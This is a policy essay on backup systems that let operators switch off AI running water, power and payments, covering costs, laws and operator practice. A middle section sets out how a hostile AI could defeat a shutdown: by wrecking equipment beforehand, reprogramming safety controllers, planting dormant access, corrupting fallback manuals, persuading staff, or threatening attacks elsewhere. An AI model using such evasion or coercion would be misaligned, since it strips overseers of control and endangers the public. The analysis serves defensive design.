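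The White House budget office expected closing Loran-C to save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years, according to AVweb's *Obama Budget May Cut Loran-C*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) called the $190 million estimate dubious because it left out the cost of demolishing the stations and cleaning up the sites.

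Congress allowed Loran-C to be closed if the Coast Guard certified that this would not harm safety at sea and DHS certified that the country did not need the system as a backup for GPS. Both did so. The official notice, U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), explained that few people still used the system and that other navigation aids were sufficient for transport. But DHS was still studying whether other critical infrastructure needed a national backup for precise time when it closed 24 stations.

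*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher et al., 2019) estimated that a 30-day GPS outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. The loss could be up to 50% higher during the spring planting season, because many farmers use GPS to guide their machinery. The estimate drew on nearly 200 experts and assumed that other countries' satellite navigation systems would fail too.

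Their findings for shipping are especially relevant to AI. GPS had brought the industry negligible economic benefit over the older technology, because ships could already navigate adequately. Yet losing GPS would now have significant consequences for ports and recreational boats, partly because Loran was gone. An operator could similarly adopt an AI for a small gain in convenience and create a large W by scrapping its previous system.

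By the break-even rule, if Loran had avoided a tenth of the losses from a $30 billion outage, keeping it at $38 million a year would have been worthwhile if the chance of such an outage was more than 1.3% a year. If it had avoided only a hundredth, the chance would have had to exceed 13%. A hundredth is quite possible, because few people had receivers and many modern uses of GPS need more precision than Loran-C offered.

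In 2018, Congress tried to restore part of what the country had lost. It required the Transportation Department to provide a land-based backup for GPS timing, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations", as quoted in Viodi's *Resilient Positioning, Navigation, and Timing* (2021). CISA's *Report on Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Backup and Complementary Capabilities* (2020) found that one timing standard could meet the needs of all critical infrastructure, but that navigation needs varied too much for a single backup. The FAA has been building its own backup for airliners, using ground stations that measure an aircraft's distance. By July 2025 it had finished 17 of 126 planned new sites and expected to continue until 2035.

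Both precedents are evidence of how governments value a fallback while the main system is working, though neither involves a machine that resists removal. Operators of AI will face the same temptation to save money.

### Why operators spend too little

When a service stops, its operator loses sales and perhaps pays compensation, but its customers bear most of the harm. Suppose the operator in the illustration bears a tenth of W. The fallback then saves it $73.6 million per shutdown instead of $736 million, and the break-even chance of a shutdown rises from 4% to 41%. If the actual chance is between those two figures, a sensible company would refuse to build a fallback that was worth the money for the country.

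The gap is wider if the AI is dangerous, because the ability to switch it off protects people who may never have been the company's customers, and the company cannot charge them for it.

Competition makes companies less willing to pay for fallbacks. If two payment companies each have two million customers and only one spends $30 million a year on a fallback, it must charge each customer $15 more a year or accept a lower profit. Its customers may not notice any benefit for a decade. A water company usually has no direct rival, but its owners and regulator may still see idle backup crews as waste.

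CISA concluded that infrastructure which stopped working without GPS would do so because of design choices, since alternatives were already available. But GPS is free, so its users have little reason to pay for an alternative. CISA saw no reason to expect wider adoption unless an alternative was very cheap or did something GPS cannot, or governments changed users' behaviour through subsidies or rules. AI isn't free, but a company that already pays for it has a similar reason not to pay for a fallback as well.

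### Who should pay?

A mandate removes the advantage of going without a fallback. The FAA requires all airlines to carry non-GPS navigation equipment, so none can undercut the others by leaving it out. The mandate should specify the service that must continue, as the FAA did for its beacons, and require a drill to prove that it does. If the mandate asked only for a backup, a company could comply by buying a generator and never connecting it to its pumps.

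Utilities with regulated tariffs can recover the cost through their customers' bills. $30 million a year spread over two million customers is $15 each. For microgrids that serve several customers, NREL has a method for calculating the cost of supplying them in normal times and emergencies, and then the lowest tariff that would cover it. Regulators have to watch what utilities buy, because many regulators let utilities earn a profit on equipment but only recover what they spend on staff. This encourages utilities to build generators and neglect the people who run them.

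Subsidies make sense when most of a fallback's benefit goes to people other than its operator. With a 5% yearly chance of a two-day shutdown, the fallback in the illustration is worth about $37 million a year to the country but less than $4 million to the operator. A subsidy of about $26 million would persuade the operator to build it and still leave the country with a net benefit. US federal grants already cover some microgrid components, and NREL researchers counted 27 supportive policies in 12 states, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Latest NREL Research Highlights*. However, grants for components don't cover the crew's wages.

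Insurers could charge less to a company that had tested its fallback. But it would not make sense for the discount to exceed the losses the insurer expected to avoid. In this example, those would be less than $4 million a year if the policy covered only the operator's own losses. Insurers might also refuse to cover the shutdown of an AI that many of their customers used, because all the claims would arrive at once.

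Making operators liable for other people's losses would give them a stronger reason to prepare, up to the point where claims would bankrupt them. But if a company had to compensate customers for an outage it caused by switching off its AI, and paid nothing for harm the AI did while running, it would be even more reluctant to switch it off. Courts or legislators would need to hold the company responsible for both, and perhaps reduce its liability for the outage if it had maintained and tested a fallback.

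Official advice may affect insurance and liability before it becomes law. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the US version of CI Fortify, the voluntary programme on isolating vital systems, to raise the standard expected of company boards in insurance disputes and litigation. An operator that ignored the advice could find it harder to argue later that it had no warning.

For a utility without competitors, the best arrangement is probably to mandate fallbacks and have customers pay for them through their bills. Banks and payment companies could pass the cost on to their customers if the mandate covered all their rivals. Small water companies may need grants, since they have few customers to share the cost of a crew.

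### When is a fallback not worth its price?

Mason, Bonomo and colleagues found in *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability*, a RAND study for DHS, that the cost of losing GPS was surprisingly low once they allowed for other technology and for people adapting, such as a ship's crew plotting a course by hand. They concluded that government spending on a new system mainly to back up GPS appeared unwarranted.

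Others disagreed. RTI International, which produced the $1 billion estimate, said in *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* that the daily loss from an outage far outweighed the cost of building backups. That comparison leaves out how likely an outage is. Inside GNSS's *PNT* noted that the RAND study conflicted with other recent government reports. RAND was more favourable to a network that provided only timing, according to GPS World's *RAND federal investment in timing network for GPS backup likely worthwhile*.

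The RAND argument depends on older methods still existing. Mason and colleagues themselves said that maintaining proven fallbacks should be a priority. Their reasoning supports keeping a waterworks' manual controls and the crews who can use them, even if it counts against building a second automated system. The argument would not apply to a plant that had already scrapped its manual controls and dismissed those crews.

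Some services can simply stop for a while. If losing an AI that recommends television programmes would do $2 million of harm, and there is a 5% chance of losing it each year, a fallback is worth at most $100,000 a year. Other services have cheaper ways to reduce the loss. The U.S. Department of Energy suggests that communities consider strengthening existing power lines or adding new ones before they build a microgrid, though another line to the same grid would not help if the AI controlled the whole grid.

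An operator can also spend too much on a fallback. Raising coverage from 80% to 90% in the illustration would save another $92 million per shutdown, worth $4.6 million a year if the yearly chance of a shutdown is 5%. If the extra coverage needed 20 more round-the-clock posts, it would cost $10 million a year. The operator should normally leave the customers it would serve without a fallback, unless one of them is a hospital.

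## Could a hostile AI get around the fallbacks?

A hostile AI, unlike a storm or a faulty update, would search for the weak point in a fallback. After several years of running a waterworks, it might know the plant better than the staff do. It could try to increase the retaliatory damage (R), or break the fallback so that the withdrawal loss (W) is as large as it would be without one.

### Damaging equipment before control passes

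A backup controller can't help if the AI has already wrecked the pumps. In March 2007, Idaho National Laboratory ran a test for the US Department of Homeland Security to see whether a cyberattack could destroy heavy machinery. The test, called Aurora, targeted a 27-ton, 2.25 MW diesel generator, according to Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack*. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, describes how the engineers repeatedly disconnected the generator from the grid and reconnected it out of step, and the mechanical stress damaged it. A video CNN obtained later that year shows the generator shaking and smoking.

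According to Langner's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014), those who understood the physics knew beforehand that the generator would break, and the Aurora test was partly meant to convince policymakers who were not engineers.

The breaker in the test operated normally, but at the wrong moments. Control Global's *Engineering and network security* points out that such an attack works through legitimate controls and may need no malicious software. An AI running closed-loop control already has access to those controls, so security software that looks for intruders might not detect the attack.

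Control Global's *18 years later* says repairs could take 9 to 18 months or longer, but this is a commentator's estimate, and the test damaged only one generator. In the earlier illustration, a full outage costs $20 million an hour, so if broken equipment kept a fifth of the service down for nine months, the loss would be about $26 billion.

#### Limits that software cannot override

Some devices prevent damage without software. In a steam turbine's mechanical overspeed trip, a spring holds a small weight inside the spinning shaft. The force pulling the weight outwards grows with the square of the speed, so at 10% above normal speed it is 21% greater. Engineers choose a spring that gives way at that point, letting the weight move out and strike a lever that shuts off the steam. Similarly, a spring holds a pressure relief valve closed until the pressure overcomes it.

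*Spring-Based Cybersecurity*, by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, describes both devices as inherently safe against cyberattack. No command can weaken a spring, although staff still have to maintain it. The device must also be large enough for the worst the AI could do, since a relief valve that can handle one pump at full power may be too small for two.

Idaho National Laboratory promotes this way of designing plants under the name cyber-informed engineering, a term that dates from 2017. Its *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* (2023) tells engineers to start with the consequences they cannot accept and look for ways to design them out. They might leave out an unneeded wireless connection, or add a relief valve or thermal fuse. *Restoring Trust*, a book chapter on the approach, quotes two of the laboratory's staff as saying that engineers must assume their computers are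 already compromised. For a plant that uses AI, the equivalent is to assume that the AI is hostile and work out what the equipment would still let it do.

Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, reviewed six standard methods and found that all of them assume safety controls work and that nobody can alter them. They recommend giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard an attacker could reach. Suppose a chemical tank has an alarm that fails one time in 10, and an automatic shutdown and a relief valve that each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 100,000 emergencies. If the AI can reach the alarm and the shutdown, and neither is given any credit, the chance of disaster rises to one in 100, which is the chance that the relief valve fails.

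Wright and colleagues also warn that analysts often dismiss accidents that would require several things to go wrong at once. Several failures rarely coincide by chance, but an attacker can cause them at the same time.

In the illustration, if physical limits capped the damage from retaliation at $1 billion instead of $5 billion, pR would fall from $500 million to $100 million. The expected harm of leaving the AI on (H) would then have to exceed these amounts before switching off made sense:

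| | R = $5bn | R capped at $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | $1,460m | $1,060m |
| 80% restored after 2 hours | $724m | $324m |

An operator with both the fallback and the cap would switch off an AI with an expected harm of $400 million, but an operator with only one of them would leave it running.

### Disabling the fallback

In 2017, attackers used malicious software now known as Triton to reach the safety shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They got in through a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. A physical key on the controllers could block new programs, but staff had reportedly left it set to allow them.

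The attack came to light because the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, apparently after the attackers made a mistake. Investigators suspected that the attackers wanted to be able to cause physical damage. The plant therefore escaped damage partly by luck, and a more careful attacker might have disabled the shutdown system while it still appeared to work.

A backup with its own gauge and power supply is still not independent if the AI can reprogram it. Operators need to look for shared parts that could make the main system and the backup fail together, and also trace every way of changing the backup, including maintenance laptops, software updates and technicians' accounts. They should keep the controller's key switch locked, with the key removed, except when somebody is there making changes. A relief valve behind the digital system would still protect the plant if all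 these precautions failed.

### Damage arranged in advance

An AI could prepare its retaliation long before anyone decides to switch it off. Human hackers appear to have done something similar. In February 2024, CISA, other US agencies and their foreign partners reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

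The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a future crisis, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. The hackers often used administrative tools already on the victims' computers, which left little malicious software to find. China denied involvement, and the agencies were inferring the purpose of the intrusion before any such disruption had happened. Still, the case shows that an intruder can stay unnoticed in essential services for years. An AI that works there would have an easier time, because nobody would question its presence.

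Switching off a hostile AI would not remove anything it had planted. This is another advantage of physical limits, since a relief valve opens at the same pressure whether the dangerous command comes from the AI or from software it left behind.

Operators should also keep one set of backups from before they installed the AI. If the AI was installed three years ago and the waterworks keeps backups for only one year, the AI may have altered every copy. A permanent record of every change the AI makes, stored where the AI can't edit it, would shorten the search for an unaltered copy. Better still, operators could give the AI no authority to install software.

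Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a "safe mode" and keeping them there until staff have verified that the threat is gone. He imagines a dormant copy that watches the news for signs that people are relaxing their precautions, and then revives itself. A week-long AI-off drill would not reveal such a copy, because the copy could stay dormant for more than a week.

### Fallbacks the AI helped to build

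Operators increasingly have AI write software and manuals, and these could include the ones for the fallback. A hostile AI could then write an emergency procedure that has staff open the valves in the wrong order, or put a flaw in the backup controller that nobody else knows about. In the grid example from Thapa and colleagues, an assistant gives unsafe advice based on a corrupted document, and other software then reuses the same wrong information, which slows the recovery.

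Reading the code may not be enough to find a hidden flaw. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how a compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine instructions, could insert a back door that appears nowhere in the code a person reads. An operator who uses one AI to check another's work may also miss a hidden flaw if the two AIs share a weakness.

The simplest solution is to build the fallback before connecting the AI. If the AI is already connected, engineers can write a new procedure by tracing the pipes and testing the valves, instead of revising the AI's documents. The backup controller should be small enough for a person to check every rule in it. Wright and colleagues found that most safety studies concentrate on the design stage and give little guidance on later operation, so operators should also repeat these checks after the AI makes changes.

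An AI can schedule pumps without information about how the fallback works. Idaho National Laboratory's guide lists controlling engineering information as one of its 12 principles, and operators could apply that principle here by keeping the plans for the fallback on paper.

### Persuading people not to switch over

A hostile AI could get around a fallback by persuading people not to use it. It might tell the shift engineer that a faulty sensor caused the alarming behaviour, or that switching over tonight would endanger patients. Some of its arguments could be true. A well-tested fallback removes the strongest of them, because the engineer knows that the water will keep running.

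Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025), in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that persuasion is an uncertain method for an AI because it may fail and give the AI away. They suggest requiring several people to authorise sensitive actions. If the AI had a 30% chance of persuading any one person, and three people had to agree independently, its chance of success would be 2.7%. The real chance would probably be higher, since an argument that convinces one person may well convince the others.

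The same rule would be a mistake for shutdown. If all three people had to agree to switch the AI off, the AI would need to persuade only one of them to refuse, and its chance of success would be about 66%. Any one of several trained people should therefore be able to switch to the fallback, but reconnecting the AI should require more than one. This would cause some unnecessary shutdowns, but with a good fallback they would do little harm. Gruetzemacher proposes a similar rule for large power systems, with physical controls for rapid shutdown and two people authenticating in person before a restart.

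Mathematics can enforce the rule for reconnection. Suppose the code that reconnects the AI is the height where a straight line crosses a graph's vertical axis, and three managers each know a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the code. An AI that fooled only one manager would learn nothing about the code, because lines in every direction pass through a single point. Real schemes use a version of this with whole numbers.

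The sceptics often cite a series of informal games from more than a decade ago, in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and tried to persuade another person to let him out. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he often succeeded, but not always. There were only a few games and both players were human, so they are weak evidence of how often a real AI would succeed. But they are a good reason not to rely on one person's judgement in the middle of an argument. A waterworks can decide in advance which readings will trigger the switch, and let a simple monitor make it without discussion.

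### Threatening something else

Even if a waterworks had a perfect fallback, an AI could still threaten to attack a hospital in another country. The Effective Altruism Forum post describes a scenario in which an AI kills 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, and frightens the rest into submission. The possible means it lists include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, poisoned food and hacked cars. A fallback for the water supply would not reduce any of these dangers.

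Even a small chance of such an attack could undo the gains from protecting the plant. In the illustration, the fallback and the cap on damage reduced the bar for switching off to $324 million. If shutdown had a 1% chance of provoking an attack elsewhere costing $50 billion, the bar would rise by $500 million, to $824 million.

But giving in may not make people safer. An AI that could carry out the attack after a shutdown order could probably also carry it out next month if people left it running. A 2% chance that it would do so would add $1 billion to H and strengthen the case for switching it off. A threat works best when people believe that obeying it will protect them, and they would have little reason to believe this of an AI that had just threatened them.

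Some remedies limit access to dangerous technology. Gruetzemacher suggests monitoring the equipment used for genetic engineering, and making autonomous robots stop unless they regularly receive authorisation from systems under human control. If the AI has copied itself around the world, switching it off at the waterworks would not end the threat. Vermeer concluded in a separate analysis that existing technical tools were unlikely to be reliable against an AI that had spread so widely. He considered shutting down the internet, which would severely disrupt essential services and probably still miss some copies.

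### Could building a fallback provoke an early attack?

A fallback makes a threat less effective once it is finished, but while it is being built, it gives a hostile AI a reason to act sooner. Suppose the AI estimates that a threat to the water supply would have a 60% chance of working today and a 70% chance next year, when the city will depend on the AI more. It has a reason to wait, unless it learns that a new fallback will reduce next year's chance to 20%, in which case it has a reason to act now.

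*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* discusses a similar incentive for states to strike early. It examines a proposal that countries deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage a rival's systems before it succeeds. The essay argues that this threat is not credible, because neither side could hit the other hard enough without nuclear weapons. The comparison with a hostile AI is loose, but an AI's incentive to strike early also matters only if it has the means to strike.

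Operators should therefore reduce what the AI can damage before improving the fallback. In the illustration, they would first install the relief valves and remove unnecessary permissions, which lowers R, and then hire and train the crews, which lowers W. Operators could also keep the work out of systems the AI can read until it is complete, and demonstrate the fallback afterwards. In a new plant the problem hardly arises, since the fallback can be ready before the AI is switched on.

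An early attack might also be less harmful than a later one, because the AI would not yet have become more capable or gained control of more equipment. Delay would have helped people only if they had used the time to make themselves safer. All of this assumes an AI that plans far ahead and compares its chances now with its chances later, and no AI is known to have timed an attack on infrastructure this way.

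### Could good fallbacks encourage riskier use?

A company that knows it can switch off its AI safely may connect the AI to more equipment, or install a new version with less testing. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, cancelling out the benefit. Later research has disputed the size of this effect. In a 2003 study of seat belt laws, for example, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant evidence of it. There is no comparable evidence about companies that use AI.

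In the illustration, the fallback alone roughly halves the average cost of a shutdown, from $1,460 million to $724 million. If the company became careless and needed to shut down its AI twice as often, its average losses from shutdowns would be about the same as without the fallback. People would also suffer the harms that made the shutdowns necessary twice as often.

A company with good fallbacks could reasonably use AI somewhat more, just as people reasonably drive faster in cars with better brakes. But a fallback mainly protects the company's own service, while much of the harm an AI does before shutdown may fall on others. Regulators could require separate evidence that the AI is safe enough to use, so that a company can't treat a fallback as a substitute for safety. A waterworks that had shown in a drill that it can run without its AI would still need evidence that the AI can safely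 control the chemical doses.

### Would physical limits hold against a far more capable AI?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that people could build useful defences even against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because it would still be subject to physics and mathematics. They say engineers should base their defences on these limits, add rules for using the defences, and state exactly what they assume the attacker can do. They present this as a hypothesis to test and don't claim that any defence would be perfect. A good one would slow the AI down, force it to spend more effort and make it more likely to be noticed.

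In the main example, an AI called AIvan tries to read a secret message between two people, Alice and Bob. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add defences, such as keeping their keys offline and shielding their equipment. Eventually they use a one-time pad, which hides a message by combining it with random numbers. If the message is 4831 and the random digits are 7205, Alice adds each pair of digits and keeps only the last digit of each sum, which gives 1036. Intercepting 1036 would not help AIvan work out the message, because every four-digit message is equally likely. More intelligence would not help him either, as long as the digits are truly random, secret and never reused.

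Physical limits can protect a waterworks in a similar way. If the pipe leaving a reservoir can carry at most 1,000 cubic metres an hour, an AI needs at least six hours to drain 6,000 cubic metres through it. Gruetzemacher builds on this argument when he says that people do not need to outsmart a superintelligence if they can rely on constraints it cannot get around.

The Effective Altruism Forum post argues in response that humans have already beaten many of the safeguards RAND recommends. The Stuxnet attack, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that had no connection to the internet, and attackers can trick people into giving away secret keys. The post also expresses doubt that physical limits would help against a superintelligence that invented new weapons, as humans invented the atomic bomb.

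These examples mostly show failures in how people used the safeguards. Stuxnet probably reached its target on a memory stick that somebody carried in, and an attacker with a stolen key can get past encryption that has no mathematical flaw. But people are part of any real defence, and an AI could still deceive a technician into bolting a relief valve shut. Physical limits can force an AI to work through people, which is slower and more likely to be noticed, but nobody can test how well people would resist a superintelligence. The argument for relying on these limits is much stronger for AI closer in ability to human attackers, whose methods engineers have studied for decades.

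The post's objection about time is harder to answer. RAND's approach requires engineers to reassess their defences repeatedly, which could take years, and AI might improve faster than they can work. A relief valve does not need updating for each new AI model, but somebody still has to find every place that needs a valve and install one.

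## Are fallbacks keeping pace with the spread of AI?

Fallbacks can get better every year and still fall behind. Suppose that a tenth of a water company's supply would stop without AI, and that its fallbacks could restore half of that loss. Switching off the AI would then cost 5% of the supply. Five years later, 30% of the supply depends on AI and better fallbacks can restore 80% of the loss, but switching off the AI would cost 6%:

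uncovered share = share that depends on AI × (1 − share of the loss the fallback restores)

To keep the uncovered share at 5%, the fallbacks would have to restore 83% of the loss.

No government appears to publish these figures for its essential services, so the evidence has to come from the laws that apply to operators, the advice operators receive and the few checks of what they can do.

### What does the law require?

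Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to build in a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state", but the Act does not require a fallback. Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state and gives no public authority the power to press the button. At a waterworks, a safe state could mean that the pumps stop or that they hold their last setting, and a town could lose its water if the supplier chose the wrong one.

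Article 15 is weaker on backups. Suppliers "may" make a system robust through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. A waterworks could therefore buy an AI that complies with the Act and have nothing to run the pumps after someone switches the AI off.

The Act also covers less infrastructure than people might expect. AI used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity counts as high-risk if it is a safety component, which the Act's introductory text describes as protecting people or equipment without being necessary for the service to function. On a literal reading, the duties apply to an AI that monitors pipes for dangerous pressure, but perhaps not to one that runs the pumps, even though losing the second would disrupt a town's supply far more.

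These duties were due to start in August 2026. Shelby describes a provisional agreement to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Other AI laws offer little more. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for stopping AI systems in seven: the EU's Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's law on AI. Only the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean acts provide a way to stop a system while it is running. In Vietnam, developers and suppliers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also order a suspension. None of the seven specifies who may authorise a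 restart.

The count understates how far the law requires fallbacks. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, which have nothing to do with power stations, and several others are voluntary standards or company policies. Perez also left out rules for activities that existed before AI, and some of those require fallbacks. The nuclear industry has rules on backups, and the FAA requires airlines to carry navigation equipment that works without GPS.

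Legal authority to stop an AI is also of little use without the technical means. Perez's collection of AI incidents includes 64 cases of physical harm in which a way to stop the AI was possible but missing. The technology was missing in 51 of them and the legal authority in 13. For other kinds of harm, the legal authority was usually missing instead. Language models did most of the sorting, and 18 of the 51 cases involved chatbots, so this is weak evidence about pumps and circuit breakers. Still, it suggests that a law for infrastructure should require operators to install the means of stopping an AI, as well as allow officials to order a stop.

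#### Bank rules that apply whatever the cause

Financial regulators come closer to requiring fallbacks. British firms must identify their important services, decide how long or large a disruption to each would be tolerable, and show that they can stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. These requirements took full effect in 2025. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires similar testing and closer control of suppliers. Shelby argues that both regimes already cover AI because they apply to anything an important service relies on. The Financial Conduct Authority has said it does not plan separate rules for AI.

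Perez, by contrast, concludes that no existing law on continuity requires the capacity to deliver a service without AI. The two claims are compatible, because Perez's examples are American rules for hospitals, electricity companies and banks, and even a British bank could stay within its limit by switching from one supplier's AI to another's. Whether it must be able to work without any AI depends on whether losing every supplier at once is a plausible scenario. After ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together in September 2026, a bank would find it difficult to argue that such a loss is implausible.

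The British government can also designate suppliers as critical third parties if their failure would threaten the financial system, and regulators can then supervise them directly. Shelby expects these to include large AI and cloud companies. A town can manage longer without its bank than without its water, but water companies have no equivalent limit for the loss of an AI.

### How Montana dropped its fallback duty

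Montana nearly required fallbacks for AI in infrastructure. The first version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure, even in part, to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a plan for continuing to operate without the AI and review it each year.

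These were two short paragraphs in a bill meant mainly to protect people's right to own and use computers. The sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, then requested an amendment that replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the bill's title with "a risk management policy", according to the Montana Legislature's text of the amendment. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that legislators removed the requirement to be able to disable the AI.

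*Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), now in force in the Montana Code Annotated, requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. The operator develops this policy after deploying the AI and has no deadline for doing so. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. A waterworks could therefore connect an AI to its pumps, remove the old control panel and write the policy later.

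Other states have started from the weaker version. The *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a bill in the state's General Assembly, also calls for risk management policies. A similar bill in New Hampshire did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

### Bills that mention the cost of a shutdown

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down fully. Before doing so, a developer would have had to consider whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill took account of withdrawal loss (W), but developers could have done little to reduce it, because only the operators of a service such as a waterworks can train its crews to work without the AI.

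The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, has the same limitation. It would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to stop their systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident, such as an AI interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

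The Secretary must consider requiring measures such as moving an operation to a backup or an earlier version of the AI, but need not require them. The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. After a shutdown order, the developer would have to notify users only "to the extent practicable", so a waterworks might get no warning before its AI stopped. A Secretary who expected that outcome would have good reason to hesitate. The bill would let officials switch off a dangerous AI, but it would do little to lower W, and a high W might stop them from doing so.

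By late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Critics think a mandate could make companies complacent. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop there. This objection is fair against a rule that companies can satisfy with a document, but weaker against one that requires them to keep the water running for three days without AI, because even a company that only just passes would have a working fallback.

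#### A duty to keep a minimum service going

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a minimum level of service whenever an AI is interrupted. Regulators would set the minimum for each sector, such as being able to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. Regulators would also need plans for working without any AI that they might order others to stop.

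Two of Perez's other proposals would reduce retaliatory damage (R). The law could require a delay before certain actions become irreversible, for example by holding a bank transfer before settlement, to give people time to intervene. It could also require suppliers to fit AI-controlled equipment with a marked manual control that anyone present could use to stop the equipment without a password or training.

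Installing a shutdown button does not guarantee that anyone will press it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past him and a marked stop button for more than 20 minutes before a transit worker stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The riders had nothing to lose by stopping the escalator. An engineer who expects that switching off an AI will cut off a city's water has a much stronger reason to hesitate, so Perez's minimum service matters as much as the button.

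### What do operators actually do?

Official advice goes further than the law. CI Fortify recommends that operators be able to run for months without outside connections, but the Australian Signals Directorate describes it only as guidance. According to Crowell & Moring, the American version advises operators to assume that telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable in a crisis, and to practise switching to manual operation, not just write plans for it.

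There is little public evidence of how many follow this advice. Some companies have begun asking AI suppliers for something like a kill switch in their contracts, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. A contract can give a company the right to stop an AI, but the company still needs something to take over the AI's work.

In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 had violated basic requirements of an existing law on risk assessments and emergency plans. The inspected systems may have been worse than average, and an incomplete plan doesn't prove that a crew can't run the pumps. But a utility that has not finished its emergency plan is unlikely to have rehearsed operating for a week without AI.

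Spain's black-start stations in 2025 and the generators at American military bases also performed worse in real tests than plans suggested. It would be sensible to assume that an untested fallback is worse than its operators claim.

### Does the fallback exist outside the document?

Shelby offers a method for finding fallbacks that exist only on paper. A firm first lists every AI that an important service relies on, including AI inside products it has bought. It then rates how badly the service would suffer without each one and whether anything else could do the job. An AI is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or supplier, "degradable" if a manual process or simpler software could take over at a tolerable level, and "irreducible" if nothing could. The two ratings produce four tiers.

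| Tier | Importance to the service | Is there an alternative? | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Tell the board, plan for losing the AI and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Yes | Set a limit for operating without the AI, and rehearse |
| 3 | Low | No | Watch that the AI does not spread into more important work |
| 4 | Low | Yes | Monitor it normally |

In Shelby's view, a written fallback plan protects a service only if the firm also pays for the people and equipment the plan needs. Human oversight counts only if the firm has enough staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough. Suppose a bank replaces fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with machine learning. The AI belongs in tier 2 if the bank keeps the old rules up to date, but it moves to tier 1 if the bank deletes them, even if the emergency plan still mentions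 them.

Shelby would also extend limits on disruption to cover wrong answers, because an AI can get worse without going offline. A firm would decide in advance how inaccurate an AI can become before staff must treat it as failed and use the fallback.

The method has weaknesses when the aim is to switch off a hostile AI. An AI counts as substitutable if a second supplier's model could replace it, but that would not help if both models failed or nobody trusted either. Each firm also sees only its own dependence, so ten banks could all name the same supplier as their backup without knowing it. Shelby acknowledges this problem and leaves it to regulators. The ratings depend on judgement, and Shelby illustrates them with invented firms, so it is not yet known whether real firms would rate themselves honestly.

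### Are the older methods disappearing?

A firm can lose a fallback without deciding to. Shelby gives the example of an AI assistant that answers customers' questions while a staffed call centre stands ready to take over. The better the assistant works, the more tempting it is to keep cutting the centre's staff, until too few are left to handle the calls.

The same can happen slowly at a company's plants. If 8% of the operators leave each year and nobody trains their replacements to work by hand, only about 43% of operators will have that training after ten years. If the company also replaces 5% of its control equipment each year with equipment that has no manual controls, half of its plants will have lost those controls by then. If each plant has one operator and the two losses are unrelated, only about 22% of plants would still have both the controls and a person trained to use them (0.5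 × 0.43).

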